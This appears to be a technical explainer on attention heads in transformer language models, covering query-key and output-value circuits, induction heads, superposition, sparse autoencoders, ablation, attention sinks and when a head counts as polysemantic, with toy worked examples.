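# Query-key and output-value polysemanticity in attention heads

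## How an attention head chooses where to look and what to write

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Most of its parts work on one position at a time, but attention heads read information at some positions and write it at another. Without them, a model could predict the next token only from the current one. A head's query and key weights determine which positions it reads, and its value and output weights determine what it then writes. A head shows query-key polysemanticity if it attends for several unrelated reasons, and output-value polysemanticity if it writes several unrelated kinds of information.

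Much of the research on heads uses GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has twelve layers with twelve heads in each, few enough for researchers to examine every head.

### From the residual stream to the head's output

At every position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which in GPT-2 small is 768 numbers long. It begins as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for the token's place in the text. Each layer reads the stream and adds its result back in, so the stream is always the sum of the starting vectors and everything earlier layers wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of attention heads on this fact. The 768 coordinates have no meaning individually, because rotating the stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior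 exactly the same.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt in which someone remembers enjoying visits to Aunt Sally. The second sentence, about times of sadness, breaks off after the word "Aunt", and Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". To make this possible, an attention head has to carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt". The head reads from "Sally", the source position, and writes to the second "Aunt", the destination position.

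The head multiplies the stream at the destination by its query matrix $W_Q$, which turns 768 numbers into a query of 64. It multiplies the stream at each source by its key matrix $W_K$ to get a key of the same size. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of the head dimension (√64 = 8). The division keeps scores in a moderate range whatever the head dimension. Positions later than the destination get a score of minus infinity, so the head cannot use information from them.

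The softmax function then turns the scores into the attention pattern by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights for one destination sum to one. Suppose three sources have scores of 2, 0 and 0. The first source receives about 79% of the attention and the other two share the rest. If the second source's score rises to 2 as well, the first source's share drops to 47%, although its own score has not changed. Because each weight depends on all the scores, explaining one score does not fully explain why a head attended where it did, a limitation that Kamath and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

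To compute what to write, the head multiplies the stream at each source by its value matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector of 64 numbers. It averages these vectors using the attention weights, then multiplies the average by its output matrix $W_O$ to get back to 768 numbers. It adds the resulting vector to the stream at the destination.

All of these steps except softmax are matrix multiplications, so the four matrices collapse into two products:

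$$\text{score}(\text{dest},\text{src})=\frac{x_{\text{dest}}^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_{\text{src}}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

$$\text{output}(\text{dest})=\sum_{\text{src}}A_{\text{dest},\text{src}}\,W_{OV}\,x_{\text{src}},\qquad W_{OV}=W_O W_V$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at a position, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head dimension and $A$ is the attention pattern. The query and key weights together form the head's QK circuit, and the value and output weights together form its OV circuit.

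Multiplying by the full products would waste a lot of computation, so no one runs a model this way, but the products are more useful to study than their factors. If we multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and $W_K$ by the transposed inverse of that matrix, the queries and keys change but the scores stay the same. The numbers in a single query therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of basis that does not affect $W_{QK}$.

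The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a head reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights, which leaves one variable scale factor per position. GPT-2 adds position information to the stream, but many newer models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, which changes the QK formula. For these models, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write the QK circuit as $W_Q^{\top}R\,W_K$, where the rotation $R$ depends on the distance between the two positions. Such a head has in effect a different QK matrix for every distance, so the same two vectors can match strongly at nearby positions and hardly at all at distant ones. The rotation does not change the OV formula.

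### What follows from the two formulas

The QK and OV circuits share no weights, so replacing a head's value and output matrices with another head's would not change where it attends on the same input. Elhage and colleagues use this separation by running the model once to record every head's attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, and ignoring layer normalisation, the next-token scores are then a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear steps, multiplying queries by keys and applying softmax, are used to compute the attention patterns. However, both circuits read the same vector at the source, so anything an earlier layer writes there can affect both.

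Each product is also much poorer than its size suggests. $W_{QK}$ in GPT-2 small has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, but everything in it passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, and so does everything in $W_{OV}$. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, and for both circuits it is at most the head dimension, here 64. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple pieces, makes the limit concrete. It rewrites the score, before the division by 8, as

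$$x_{\text{dest}}^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_{\text{src}}=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_{\text{dest}})\,(v_k\cdot x_{\text{src}})$$

Each term multiplies a strength $\sigma_k$ by the destination vector's component along one direction $u_k$ and the source vector's component along a partner direction $v_k$. Any part of the source vector outside the span of the 64 directions $v_k$ has no effect on the score. Similarly, the OV circuit reads at most 64 directions at the source and writes into at most 64 at the destination. According to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026), trained heads generally have 64 nonzero singular values, but their effective rank is often far smaller because many of those values are small.

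The two formulas also take different inputs. The score depends on both the destination and the source, while the vector $W_{OV}\,x_{\text{src}}$ depends only on the source. The destination affects what is written only through the attention weight, a single number that scales the vector. If two later positions attend equally to "Sally", they receive the same contribution from it, even if they attend to it for different reasons. This limits how much a head can adjust what it writes according to why it attends.

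### The induction head

The head that carries "Sally" forward belongs to the best-understood type, the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A is here "Aunt" and B is "Sally". One can state a rule of this sort, a behaviour, as a condition for attending and a result written:

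- *QK condition:* attend to a position if the token just before it is the same as the current token.
- *OV result:* raise the probability of the token found at the attended position.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, a 2024 paper, calls the two halves of an induction head prefix matching and copying. Neither is defined in terms of the other, so a head with the same QK condition and a different OV circuit would attend to the same positions but write something different.

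The induction head has to match "Aunt", but the key at "Sally" comes from the stream at "Sally". An earlier head, called a previous-token head, makes the match possible by attending from each position to the one before and writing that token's identity into the stream at the current position. The stream at "Sally" therefore already contains information about "Aunt" when the induction head computes its keys. The two heads must be in different layers, so one-layer models have no induction heads.

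Often there is no earlier occurrence to find, but the head must still attend somewhere because its attention weights must sum to one. In the small models studied by Elhage and colleagues, it attends to the first token of the text, where the value vector is small, so it writes almost nothing. A large attention weight therefore doesn't prove that the head moved any information.

To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues use sequences of random tokens that repeat. On ordinary text, a head might pick out "Sally" because names tend to follow "Aunt". Random tokens have no such regularities, so a head that still attends to the right place must be using the repetition. Elhage and colleagues had earlier used the weights to test the two halves of the mechanism, matching and copying, separately. A matrix that copies tends to have positive eigenvalues, meaning roughly that it keeps vectors pointing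 in the same direction, and so does a QK matrix that matches like with like. In their two-layer model, the induction heads were at the extreme on both measures. They considered this strong evidence for the mechanism but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some of the tokens the head attends to.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

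Describing what a head matches or copies in general, beyond single tokens, requires units smaller than the whole stream. The usual unit is the feature, a direction in the model's activations that stands for one recognisable property, such as "this is a first name". If the stream is a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$ at the destination and $b_j$ at the source, the score splits into pairs:

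$$x_{\text{dest}}^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_{\text{src}}=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,b_j\,\left(f_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,f_j\right)$$

Each pair of features has a fixed number, the bracket on the right, that gives how much the two together raise or lower the score. The head writes $W_{OV}f_j$ when it attends to a position where feature $j$ is present. Kamath and colleagues applied this split to the heads that move "Aunt" onto "Sally" and found that one kind of pair dominated the scores, with "first name" at the destination and "title preceding a name" at the source. So these heads, which look like plain previous-token heads on this prompt, were responding at least partly to content. The analysis left out the effect of position.

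A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to represent many more properties than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has independent dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each was rarely active, it began to store the others too, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. Superposition is one explanation for why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, while some are monosemantic, meaning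 they serve a single purpose. It also means that an attention head whose circuits have rank 64 can use more than 64 features, although at most 64 of their directions are independent.

If features overlap like this, inspecting coordinates will not reveal them. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual form:

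$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes how active each feature is, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature directions. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and pushes most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. According to *DECODE* (2026), a typical dictionary holds between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand. A separate step after training produces their descriptions. A dictionary may not divide things up the way the model does. *DECODE* describes cases of "incoherent splitting", in which, for instance, two features each cover an arbitrary share of mathematical terms with no discernible difference between them.

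### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to test whether a model depends on what a weight matrix or feature appears to represent, because a readable matrix or a well-labelled feature does not show this by itself. They remove or replace part of the computation and measure what changes. Setting a head's output to zero also removes its average output, a constant to which later layers have adjusted, and this can make the head look more important than it is. Wang therefore replaced each head's attention-weighted value vector with its average over many texts.

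The test measured copying. The model was given a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and the score was how much better it predicted the repeat than the original. Ablating the five strongest induction heads of GPT-2 small removed 60.8% of that advantage, compared with a median of 0.5% for random sets of five heads from the same layers. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, ablating the top five removed only 4.7%, but ablating the whole group of 47 heads that Wang had picked out from the weights, which includes those five, removed 93.4%. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the ablated head does nothing, because other heads may do the same work.

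Removing a whole head removes both its QK and OV circuits, so it is a poor way to tell their effects apart. In a set of heads linking "Sally" to the second "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits. The OV circuits still received the full vector, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. The researchers had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result, probably because later heads began attending to "Sally" when the altered ones stopped. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

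## What it means for either half of a head to be mixed

Kamath and colleagues could change where heads attended without changing what they would write from a given position. Because the query-key and output-value circuits are separate in this way, we can ask how many purposes each one serves. Papers usually call a whole head polysemantic, which doesn't specify whether it attends for several reasons, writes several kinds of information, or both.

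A head shows QK polysemanticity if no single description covers when it attends. It shows OV polysemanticity if no single description covers how the information it writes depends on the position it reads. A head that writes "Sally" in one text and "Paris" in another may still follow a single OV rule, because it may be copying both times. A circuit is clean if one description covers it and mixed otherwise.

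### A toy head with two rules

A made-up head shows how clean and mixed circuits combine. Its attention rules come from a real head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found attending between the two halves of a year, between the pieces of a long word, and from a newline to an earlier newline. (The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776".) The toy version has only the year rule and the newline rule:

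$$W_{QK}=8\,(a_1b_1^{\top}+a_2b_2^{\top})$$

On the destination side, $a_1$ is the feature "this token is the last three digits of a year" and $a_2$ is "this token is a newline". On the source side, $b_1$ is "this token is 1" and $b_2$ is "this token is a newline". Every feature has length one, and different features are at right angles. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the head chooses among ten earlier positions and does not divide its scores by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

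At the destination "776", only $a_1$ is present. If one of the ten sources is the "1" of the same year, its score is 8. The other nine score 0, even if some of them are newlines, because the matrix pairs $a_1$ only with $b_1$. The "1" therefore receives $e^8/(e^8+9)=0.997$ of the attention. A newline attends to an earlier newline with the same weight. At any other destination all ten scores are 0, so each source receives 0.1 and the head writes an average of them.

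We can pair this QK circuit with either of two OV circuits:

$$W_{OV}^{\text{copy}}=\sum_{X}s_X\,t_X^{\top},\qquad W_{OV}^{\text{mixed}}=d_1c_1^{\top}+d_2c_2^{\top}$$

The copying circuit has one term for every token $X$ in the vocabulary. Each term reads the feature $t_X$, "this token is X", and writes $s_X$, which raises the probability of X. The mixed circuit reads two features that earlier layers may have written at the source, rather than the token itself. If the word just before the source is a month ($c_1$), the circuit writes "this is part of a date" ($d_1$). If a bracket is open at the source ($c_2$), it writes "a closing bracket is due" ($d_2$).

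For a clean QK circuit, we drop the newline rule and keep $W_{QK}=8\,a_1b_1^{\top}$. That gives four heads:

| | OV clean (copying) | OV mixed (dates and brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| QK clean (year rule only) | From "776", attends to "1" and copies it | From "776", attends to "1", then writes about a date, a bracket or both |
| QK mixed (year and newline rules) | From "776", attends to "1"; from a newline, attends to an earlier newline; copies either | Attends for either reason, then writes about a date, a bracket or both |

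The two heads in the top row have identical attention patterns on every text, so the patterns can't show that one of them is mixed. That head can be mixed only because the vectors of the "1"s it attends to differ with context. In "July 1776" the "1" follows a month, and in "(born 1776" it is inside a bracket. If every "1" had the same vector, the head would write the same thing each time, whatever its OV matrix contained.

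The bottom-right head has two reasons for attending and two kinds of output, which combine into four behaviours. It cannot apply the year rule only to dates and the newline rule only to brackets, because the OV circuit's output depends only on the source. Elhage and colleagues saw this effect in one-layer models. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. In each case the head attends from the preposition to "keep", and what it writes depends on "keep" alone. They found such errors often but thought the model probably still benefited overall.

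### Why variety does not make a head mixed

Rank is a poor guide to how many purposes a circuit serves, and so is the number of different things a head reads or writes. In the toy example, the copying circuit has a term for every token and in GPT-2 small could use all 64 independent directions available to it, while the mixed circuit uses two.

Induction heads illustrate this best, since they can match any token and copy any token. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes both halves of such a head as rules over all features at once. For a feature $X$, there is a related feature $\text{prev}(X)$, meaning that $X$ was present at the previous token, and another, $\text{say}(X)$, that leads the model to produce a token with that feature. In this notation an idealised induction head is, up to a scale factor,

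$$W_{QK}=\sum_X X\,\text{prev}(X)^{\top},\qquad W_{OV}=\sum_X \text{say}(X)\,X^{\top}$$

Each sum may have thousands of terms, all of the same form. Olah also expects that the directions for a transformed feature such as $\text{prev}(X)$ will often be a linear transformation of the original directions. Someone who has seen the head match "Aunt" and copy "Sally" can predict what it will do with two words that have not appeared together before. The toy QK matrix has only two terms, but knowing that year endings attend to "1" would not help anyone predict that newlines attend to newlines.

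A single rule can produce many different features in an attention head's output. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on the attention outputs of a two-layer model and picked out 586 features that, judging by the weights, came mainly from one induction head. One of these features is active where "board" is about to complete a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text. They then tested whether each feature stayed inactive the first time its predicted token followed a given token and became active when the pair was repeated. This held in more than 60% of cases for 450 of the 586 features, compared with 3 of 500 features that had little to do with the head. One rule therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the head's features, so counting features would overstate how many different things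 the head does. The other 136 may mean that the head also does something else, or the test may have been too crude to recognise them.

A circuit counts as clean if one description covers its behavior across the full range of text the model handles, including text that nobody used to come up with the description. The toy head with two attention rules would look clean if it were tested only on prompts that contain years but no newlines.

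Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, needed a numerical counterpart to this idea. They wanted to train a layer of many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer, with each behaviour in its own head, so they looked for a penalty that would separate unrelated behaviours without breaking up induction. For each head, the penalty they settled on is

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_{*}\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_{*}\right)^{\beta},\qquad \tfrac12<\beta<1$$

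where $\lVert W\rVert_{*}$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the strengths $\sigma_k$ in the singular value decomposition of $W$. Suppose that a model has learned two unrelated word associations, each of which needs a QK circuit and an OV circuit of strength 1. If both are in one head, each norm is 2 and the penalty is $4^{\beta}$. If they are in separate heads, the total is $1+1=2$. Since $\beta$ is above ½, $4^{\beta}$ is more than 2, and the penalty favours two heads.

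An induction head matches along some number $N$ of directions and moves information along $M$ others. Any match can occur with any content, so replacing the head would take $N\times M$ single-direction heads. At strength 1 per direction, the penalty would total $NM$ for these heads but only $(NM)^{\beta}$ for the original head. Since $\beta$ is below 1, the penalty favours keeping the head whole.

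This comes close to the one-description test but can give a different result. The penalty would split the toy head with two attention rules and a copying circuit, because the year rule only has to copy "1" and the newline rule only has to copy newlines. But it would not split the head that is mixed on both sides, because either reason for attending can go with either output, much as in induction. The penalty depends on whether matches and contents combine freely, not on whether a person could describe them in one phrase.

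### How general the description may be

Whether a head counts as mixed depends partly on how broadly the researcher describes its function. Almost any head has a single purpose if the description is vague enough. For example, "reads earlier text and adjusts the prediction" fits all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. An induction head, on the other hand, can be described so narrowly that it becomes thousands of separate rules, one for each token.

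In a survey of GPT-2 small's attention heads, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten SAE features most closely tied to each head. All ten features for head 5.10 seem to track what a text is about and raise the probability of words related to that context. Their annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the contexts are unrelated. They called this label conservative and said the head could plausibly count as a monosemantic "context" head if the contexts were grouped more broadly. In their view, heads lie on a spectrum from monosemantic to polysemantic.

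Both labels fit the ten features, but they imply different behavior on other texts. A general context head should also respond to topics outside the ten, for instance by making "hive" and "honey" more likely in a text about beekeeping. The general label would be justified if the head did this for most topics, because one rule would cover them, but not if it responded only to a handful of unrelated topics. Ten features are too few to tell which is the case.

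Luger and colleagues had a similar problem with another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It copied in every example they checked, but different features determined what it copied in different kinds of text. Their best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they were not fully convinced, partly because they had no description precise enough to test. They note that with such a description, they could check every example in their dataset and have another model look for any that did not fit.

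A description can also be slightly wrong without the head being mixed. The attention patterns of the real head with the year rule suggested that the rule covered every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. This is better described as an error in the rule's stated range than as a second purpose for the head.

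### Polysemanticity without superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) uses "polysemanticity" to describe how neural networks often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron. Researchers often equate it with superposition, but Chan (2024) argues for distinguishing the two in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron or head seems to respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is only one possible explanation for it.

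Polysemanticity could have other explanations. In a layer of two neurons, two features could lie along the diagonals, at right angles to each other. Each neuron would respond to both features, but a rotation would separate them perfectly, which is impossible for three features in two dimensions. Chan also mentions non-linear representations and computations that do not use features in the usual sense. These were only possibilities, since Chan had no concrete demonstration from a real model.

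*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) conflates polysemanticity with superposition. Its discussion of polysemantic heads starts from the fact that networks represent far more features than they have dimensions, then warns that if heads exhibit superposition, ablating one will disrupt several unrelated functions. The warning is correct, but it applies to any polysemantic head. Ablating the toy head with two attention rules would disable both, although its features are all at right angles and none are in superposition.

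For attention heads there is a further reason to separate the two, which Luger and colleagues set out. A neuron always writes along the same direction, and only the amount varies. Suppose that a neuron responds both to months and to open brackets. It would write

$$(c_1\cdot x+c_2\cdot x)\,d$$

and a later layer reading along $d$ would receive the same signal in either case. To tell them apart, it would have to consult other neurons, and a feature that can be read only from a combination of overlapping neurons is in superposition by definition. The mixed OV circuit in the toy example writes

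$$(c_1\cdot x)\,d_1+(c_2\cdot x)\,d_2$$

whenever it attends fully to $x$. A later layer reading along $d_1$ receives 1 for a month and 0 for a bracket, so it can distinguish them from this head's output alone. The head is polysemantic without any superposition.

A head can keep its outputs from interfering only while it has an orthogonal direction for each. If it has more outputs than dimensions, some must overlap. With three outputs in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart, a later layer reading along one direction would pick up −0.5 whenever one of the others was active. A polysemantic head may therefore involve superposition or not. Counting its purposes settles the question only if they need more orthogonal directions than the head has.

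The argument from output directions applies to the OV circuit but not to the QK circuit, because an attention weight does not indicate which rule produced it. This is often harmless, since the destination's own token is still in the residual stream and later layers can use it to tell "776" from a newline. It matters when two rules lead to the same source token but require different outputs. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that a model that needs more of these rules than it has heads cannot give each rule its own head and may resort to superposition. In that situation, QK polysemanticity and superposition are closely linked, although neither implies the other in general.

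Some evidence suggests that trained heads can be mixed even when there are enough directions to represent features separately. In *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, transformers learned to predict artificial sequences governed by several independent factors, and the residual stream represented each factor in its own orthogonal subspace. Some heads still contributed to several factors. Each factor constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions to it, so that sum can be divided among the heads in many ways. The setting is artificial, but the correct computation is known, so the researchers could distinguish a mixed head from one they had failed to understand.

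The evidence is weaker for real language models. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small combines entity recognition, a bias towards novelty and inhibition in orthogonal subspaces. However, the method uses singular value decomposition, which always produces orthogonal directions, so it would return orthogonal subspaces even for a head in superposition. The three functions may also be related. Earlier work identified head 9.9 as one that copies names, and all three could be parts of choosing which name to copy.

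Luger and colleagues have not determined whether superposition is involved in their head with the year and newline rules. To test directly whether the head is polysemantic, they suggest finding weights for three separate heads, one for each of its behaviours, and checking that together they reproduce the original's output. Success would confirm that the head is mixed but would not rule out superposition, because other heads might still carry out part of the same behaviours.

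## How a head comes to attend for several unrelated reasons

The toy head can hold a year rule and a newline rule at once because its attention score is a sum over pairs of features. Written out, the score is

$$\text{score}=8\,(a_1\cdot x_{\text{dest}})(b_1\cdot x_{\text{src}})+8\,(a_2\cdot x_{\text{dest}})(b_2\cdot x_{\text{src}})$$

Only the first term can be nonzero at "776", and only the second at a newline. Each rule takes up one direction on the query side and one on the key side, and deleting one rule would not affect the other. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 dimensions, so it could hold 64 rules of this kind without interference.

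This shows that rules can share a head, but not why training would produce this sharing. Researchers who found several attention patterns in head 1.4 of a small four-layer model conjectured, but did not test, that models use one head for many purposes because it saves parameters. The idea is plausible, since a head in GPT-2 small has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, not counting biases, and a rule as simple as the year rule needs only one of the head's 64 dimensions. But developers fix the number of heads before training, so sharing cannot make the model smaller and can at most leave room for other rules.

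When there are enough dimensions, training seems to keep a head's rules separate. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, added an attention head to the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and trained the features and the attention weights together. They chose pairs of features, one for the destination and one for the source, and set how much each pair should add to the attention score. In a run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, each of the 20 chosen pairs ended up with its own term in the singular value decomposition of $W_{QK}$. In a smaller run, the most important pair had its own term after about 1,500 training steps and the next after about 4,000. Training also moved the features until those the head used were at right angles to the rest.

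### Alternative and joint reasons

A head's reasons for attending are alternative if any one of them is enough to make it attend, and joint if several matches have to add up before it attends. Joint reasons are parts of a single condition, so they do not make a head polysemantic.

Kamath and colleagues found two matches between features when Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the destination matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the source. A feature for the name of an aunt or uncle at the destination also matched the same feature at the source. The cross pairs, such as "Mary" with the name of an aunt or uncle, contributed little, so the matches need at least two dimensions. However, both matches serve the same purpose of finding the rest of this aunt's name.

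Algebraically, these two matches look just like the year and newline rules. Whether two matches work as alternatives or jointly depends on how strong they are compared with the scores of other positions. Suppose that the first token of the text always scores 6, which gives the head somewhere to attend when nothing matches, and that all other positions score too low to matter. A source then receives the following share of attention:

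| Matches present at the source | Each match adds 4 | Each match adds 8 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The head needs both matches if each adds 4, but either is enough if each adds 8. The QK matrix has rank two in both cases, so a rank above one does not show that a head is polysemantic. Having alternative reasons to attend does not show it either, unless those reasons are unrelated. For example, a head that attends to either "Aunt" or "Uncle" has alternative reasons, but they are related because both words are titles of relatives.

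To tell the two cases apart, researchers can remove one match and see whether the head still attends. The "Aunt Sally" experiment came close to this. According to Kamath and colleagues, the heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Suppressing the aunt-or-uncle features in the QK circuits stopped the model from answering "Sally", so the search for names was not enough by itself, and the two searches look like joint reasons on this prompt.

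Real heads often use a few directions at once. Franco and colleagues studied Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a task where it has to name the right one of two people. In heads already known to matter for this task, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for the attention paid to a token. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so a direction that looks negligible in the weights may still matter on particular text. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors, attention no longer depended on just a few of them. This suggests that the directions are meaningful, but it does not show how many purposes a head has, since several directions can serve one rule.

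A rank of one would not prove that a head has a single purpose either. Consider

$$W_{QK}=8\,(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)^{\top}$$

This matrix uses one direction on each side. It makes "776" attend to "1" and newlines attend to newlines, but it also makes "776" attend to newlines and newlines attend to "1", because the head no longer distinguishes the two conditions. Merging unrelated features like this is harmful, but merging is useful when the features should all have the same effect. Luger and colleagues found useful merging in the copying head that they suspect is monosemantic. Its key weights map a feature for "correct answer" close to other features that mark relevant content, although these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. Many features that look like separate reasons in the stream may therefore be a single reason for the head to attend.

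### When no rule applies, or several do

At most positions in a text, neither of the toy head's rules applies. Many heads then attend mostly to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, as induction heads do when there is nothing to copy. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes head 16.25 of Llama 2-7B, which is active on computer code but attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text. If researchers tested a head like this only on prose, it could easily seem to do nothing.

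The same researchers reproduced the effect in a one-layer model trained on sequences of characters. In these sequences, each of three trigger characters was followed by a copy of the character before it. Every other character was followed by one drawn from ordinary letter statistics. At a trigger, the trained head attended to the preceding character. Elsewhere, it attended to the start of the sequence, where the value vector was very small.

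The first token can serve as a resting place for almost any destination because its score hardly depends on the query. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that its key is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so it acts like a constant bias. Guo and colleagues also found that the first token's score is nearly identical across destinations. The fixed score of 6 in the table is therefore a reasonable simplification, and a match draws attention only if it scores higher than that.

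Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force a softmax model to form an attention sink. In one such task, the model must write the average of the preceding content when it reaches a trigger token and write nothing everywhere else. If a head spread its attention over ordinary tokens when there was no trigger, its value weights would have to erase their content to keep the output at zero, but the head needs that content when the trigger appears. A one-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. With several layers, the proof guarantees this only for some layer and some position. A model can solve the task without a sink if it replaces softmax with a function that lets all attention weights be zero.

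Ran-Milo compares this task to a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. This default does not make the head polysemantic, because the head writes almost nothing when it attends to the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, suggest that the default has a broader benefit, which is to keep a model from mixing information between positions too much.

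A head that attends heavily to one token, called a sink, is not always inactive. In a large image model, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two groups of heads whose attention patterns were too similar to tell them apart. In one group, the value vector at the sink was less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting it to zero had little effect. In the other, it had normal length, and the heads sent nearly the same information to every position. These results come from image models, but they are a reason to check the value vector before concluding that a language model's head is inactive because it attends to the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) also reports that when a model was given a learned sink for unused attention, some heads used it, while others still attended mostly to the first token.

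Different score levels can also rank one rule above another. Suppose a head gives 12 to an earlier mention of the same person, 8 to any other name and 4 to the first token. With one earlier mention and one other name, the earlier mention receives 98% of the attention. Without an earlier mention, the other name receives 98%, and if there are no names, the head defaults to the first token. The head therefore follows the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" without a separate mechanism for checking whether A is present. The ranking is not absolute, because many lower-scoring tokens can together outweigh a higher-scoring one. Ten other names would reduce the earlier mention's share to 85%, and about 55 would together receive as much attention as it does.

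Luger and colleagues leave open how often real heads use this kind of priority, because they studied one pair of positions at a time, and competition between sources cannot show up in a single pair. Another head they examined shows how much competition can matter. They gave the model 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's query for a country pointed away from the keys of that country's cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, but was almost unrelated to the keys of foreign cities, at +0.01, so the foreign city received the most attention only because the head suppressed the others.

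### More rules than dimensions

Rules begin to interfere when a head has more of them than it has dimensions. For example, a head with two dimensions could have six rules whose directions are spaced 60 degrees apart. Each rule's query and key both point in that rule's direction. If a matching query and key score 8, a query for one rule and a key for another score $8\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Keys for the two neighbouring rules therefore score 4, and keys for the other three score −4 or −8.

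With one neighbouring key in the text, the correct source still receives

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{4}}=0.98$$

of the attention. With ten, its share falls to 0.85. Six rules at right angles would need six dimensions, but wrong keys would then score 0, and ten of them would leave the match with more than 0.99.

Crowding does more harm when the correct source is missing. If the text contains one neighbouring key and nine positions that score 0, the neighbouring key receives 86% of the attention, although its rule does not apply. A first token that scores 6 would cut this to 12%, but it would also take 12% of the attention when a correct match is present. Doubling all the scores reduces both errors to about 2%. A head can therefore make up for some crowding with larger weights, but they also push its attention closer to all-or-nothing.

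Crowded rules interfere little if they rarely apply in the same text. If one text in a hundred contains ten neighbouring keys and the others contain none, the correct source loses about 0.0015 of the attention on average. A rule for computer code and a rule for French poetry therefore interfere less in the same head than two rules that both apply to ordinary prose. Rarely active features can share dimensions in *Toy Models of Superposition* for the same reason. Crowding among the directions that a head writes is a separate problem, because a head can match queries to the right keys and still mix its outputs.

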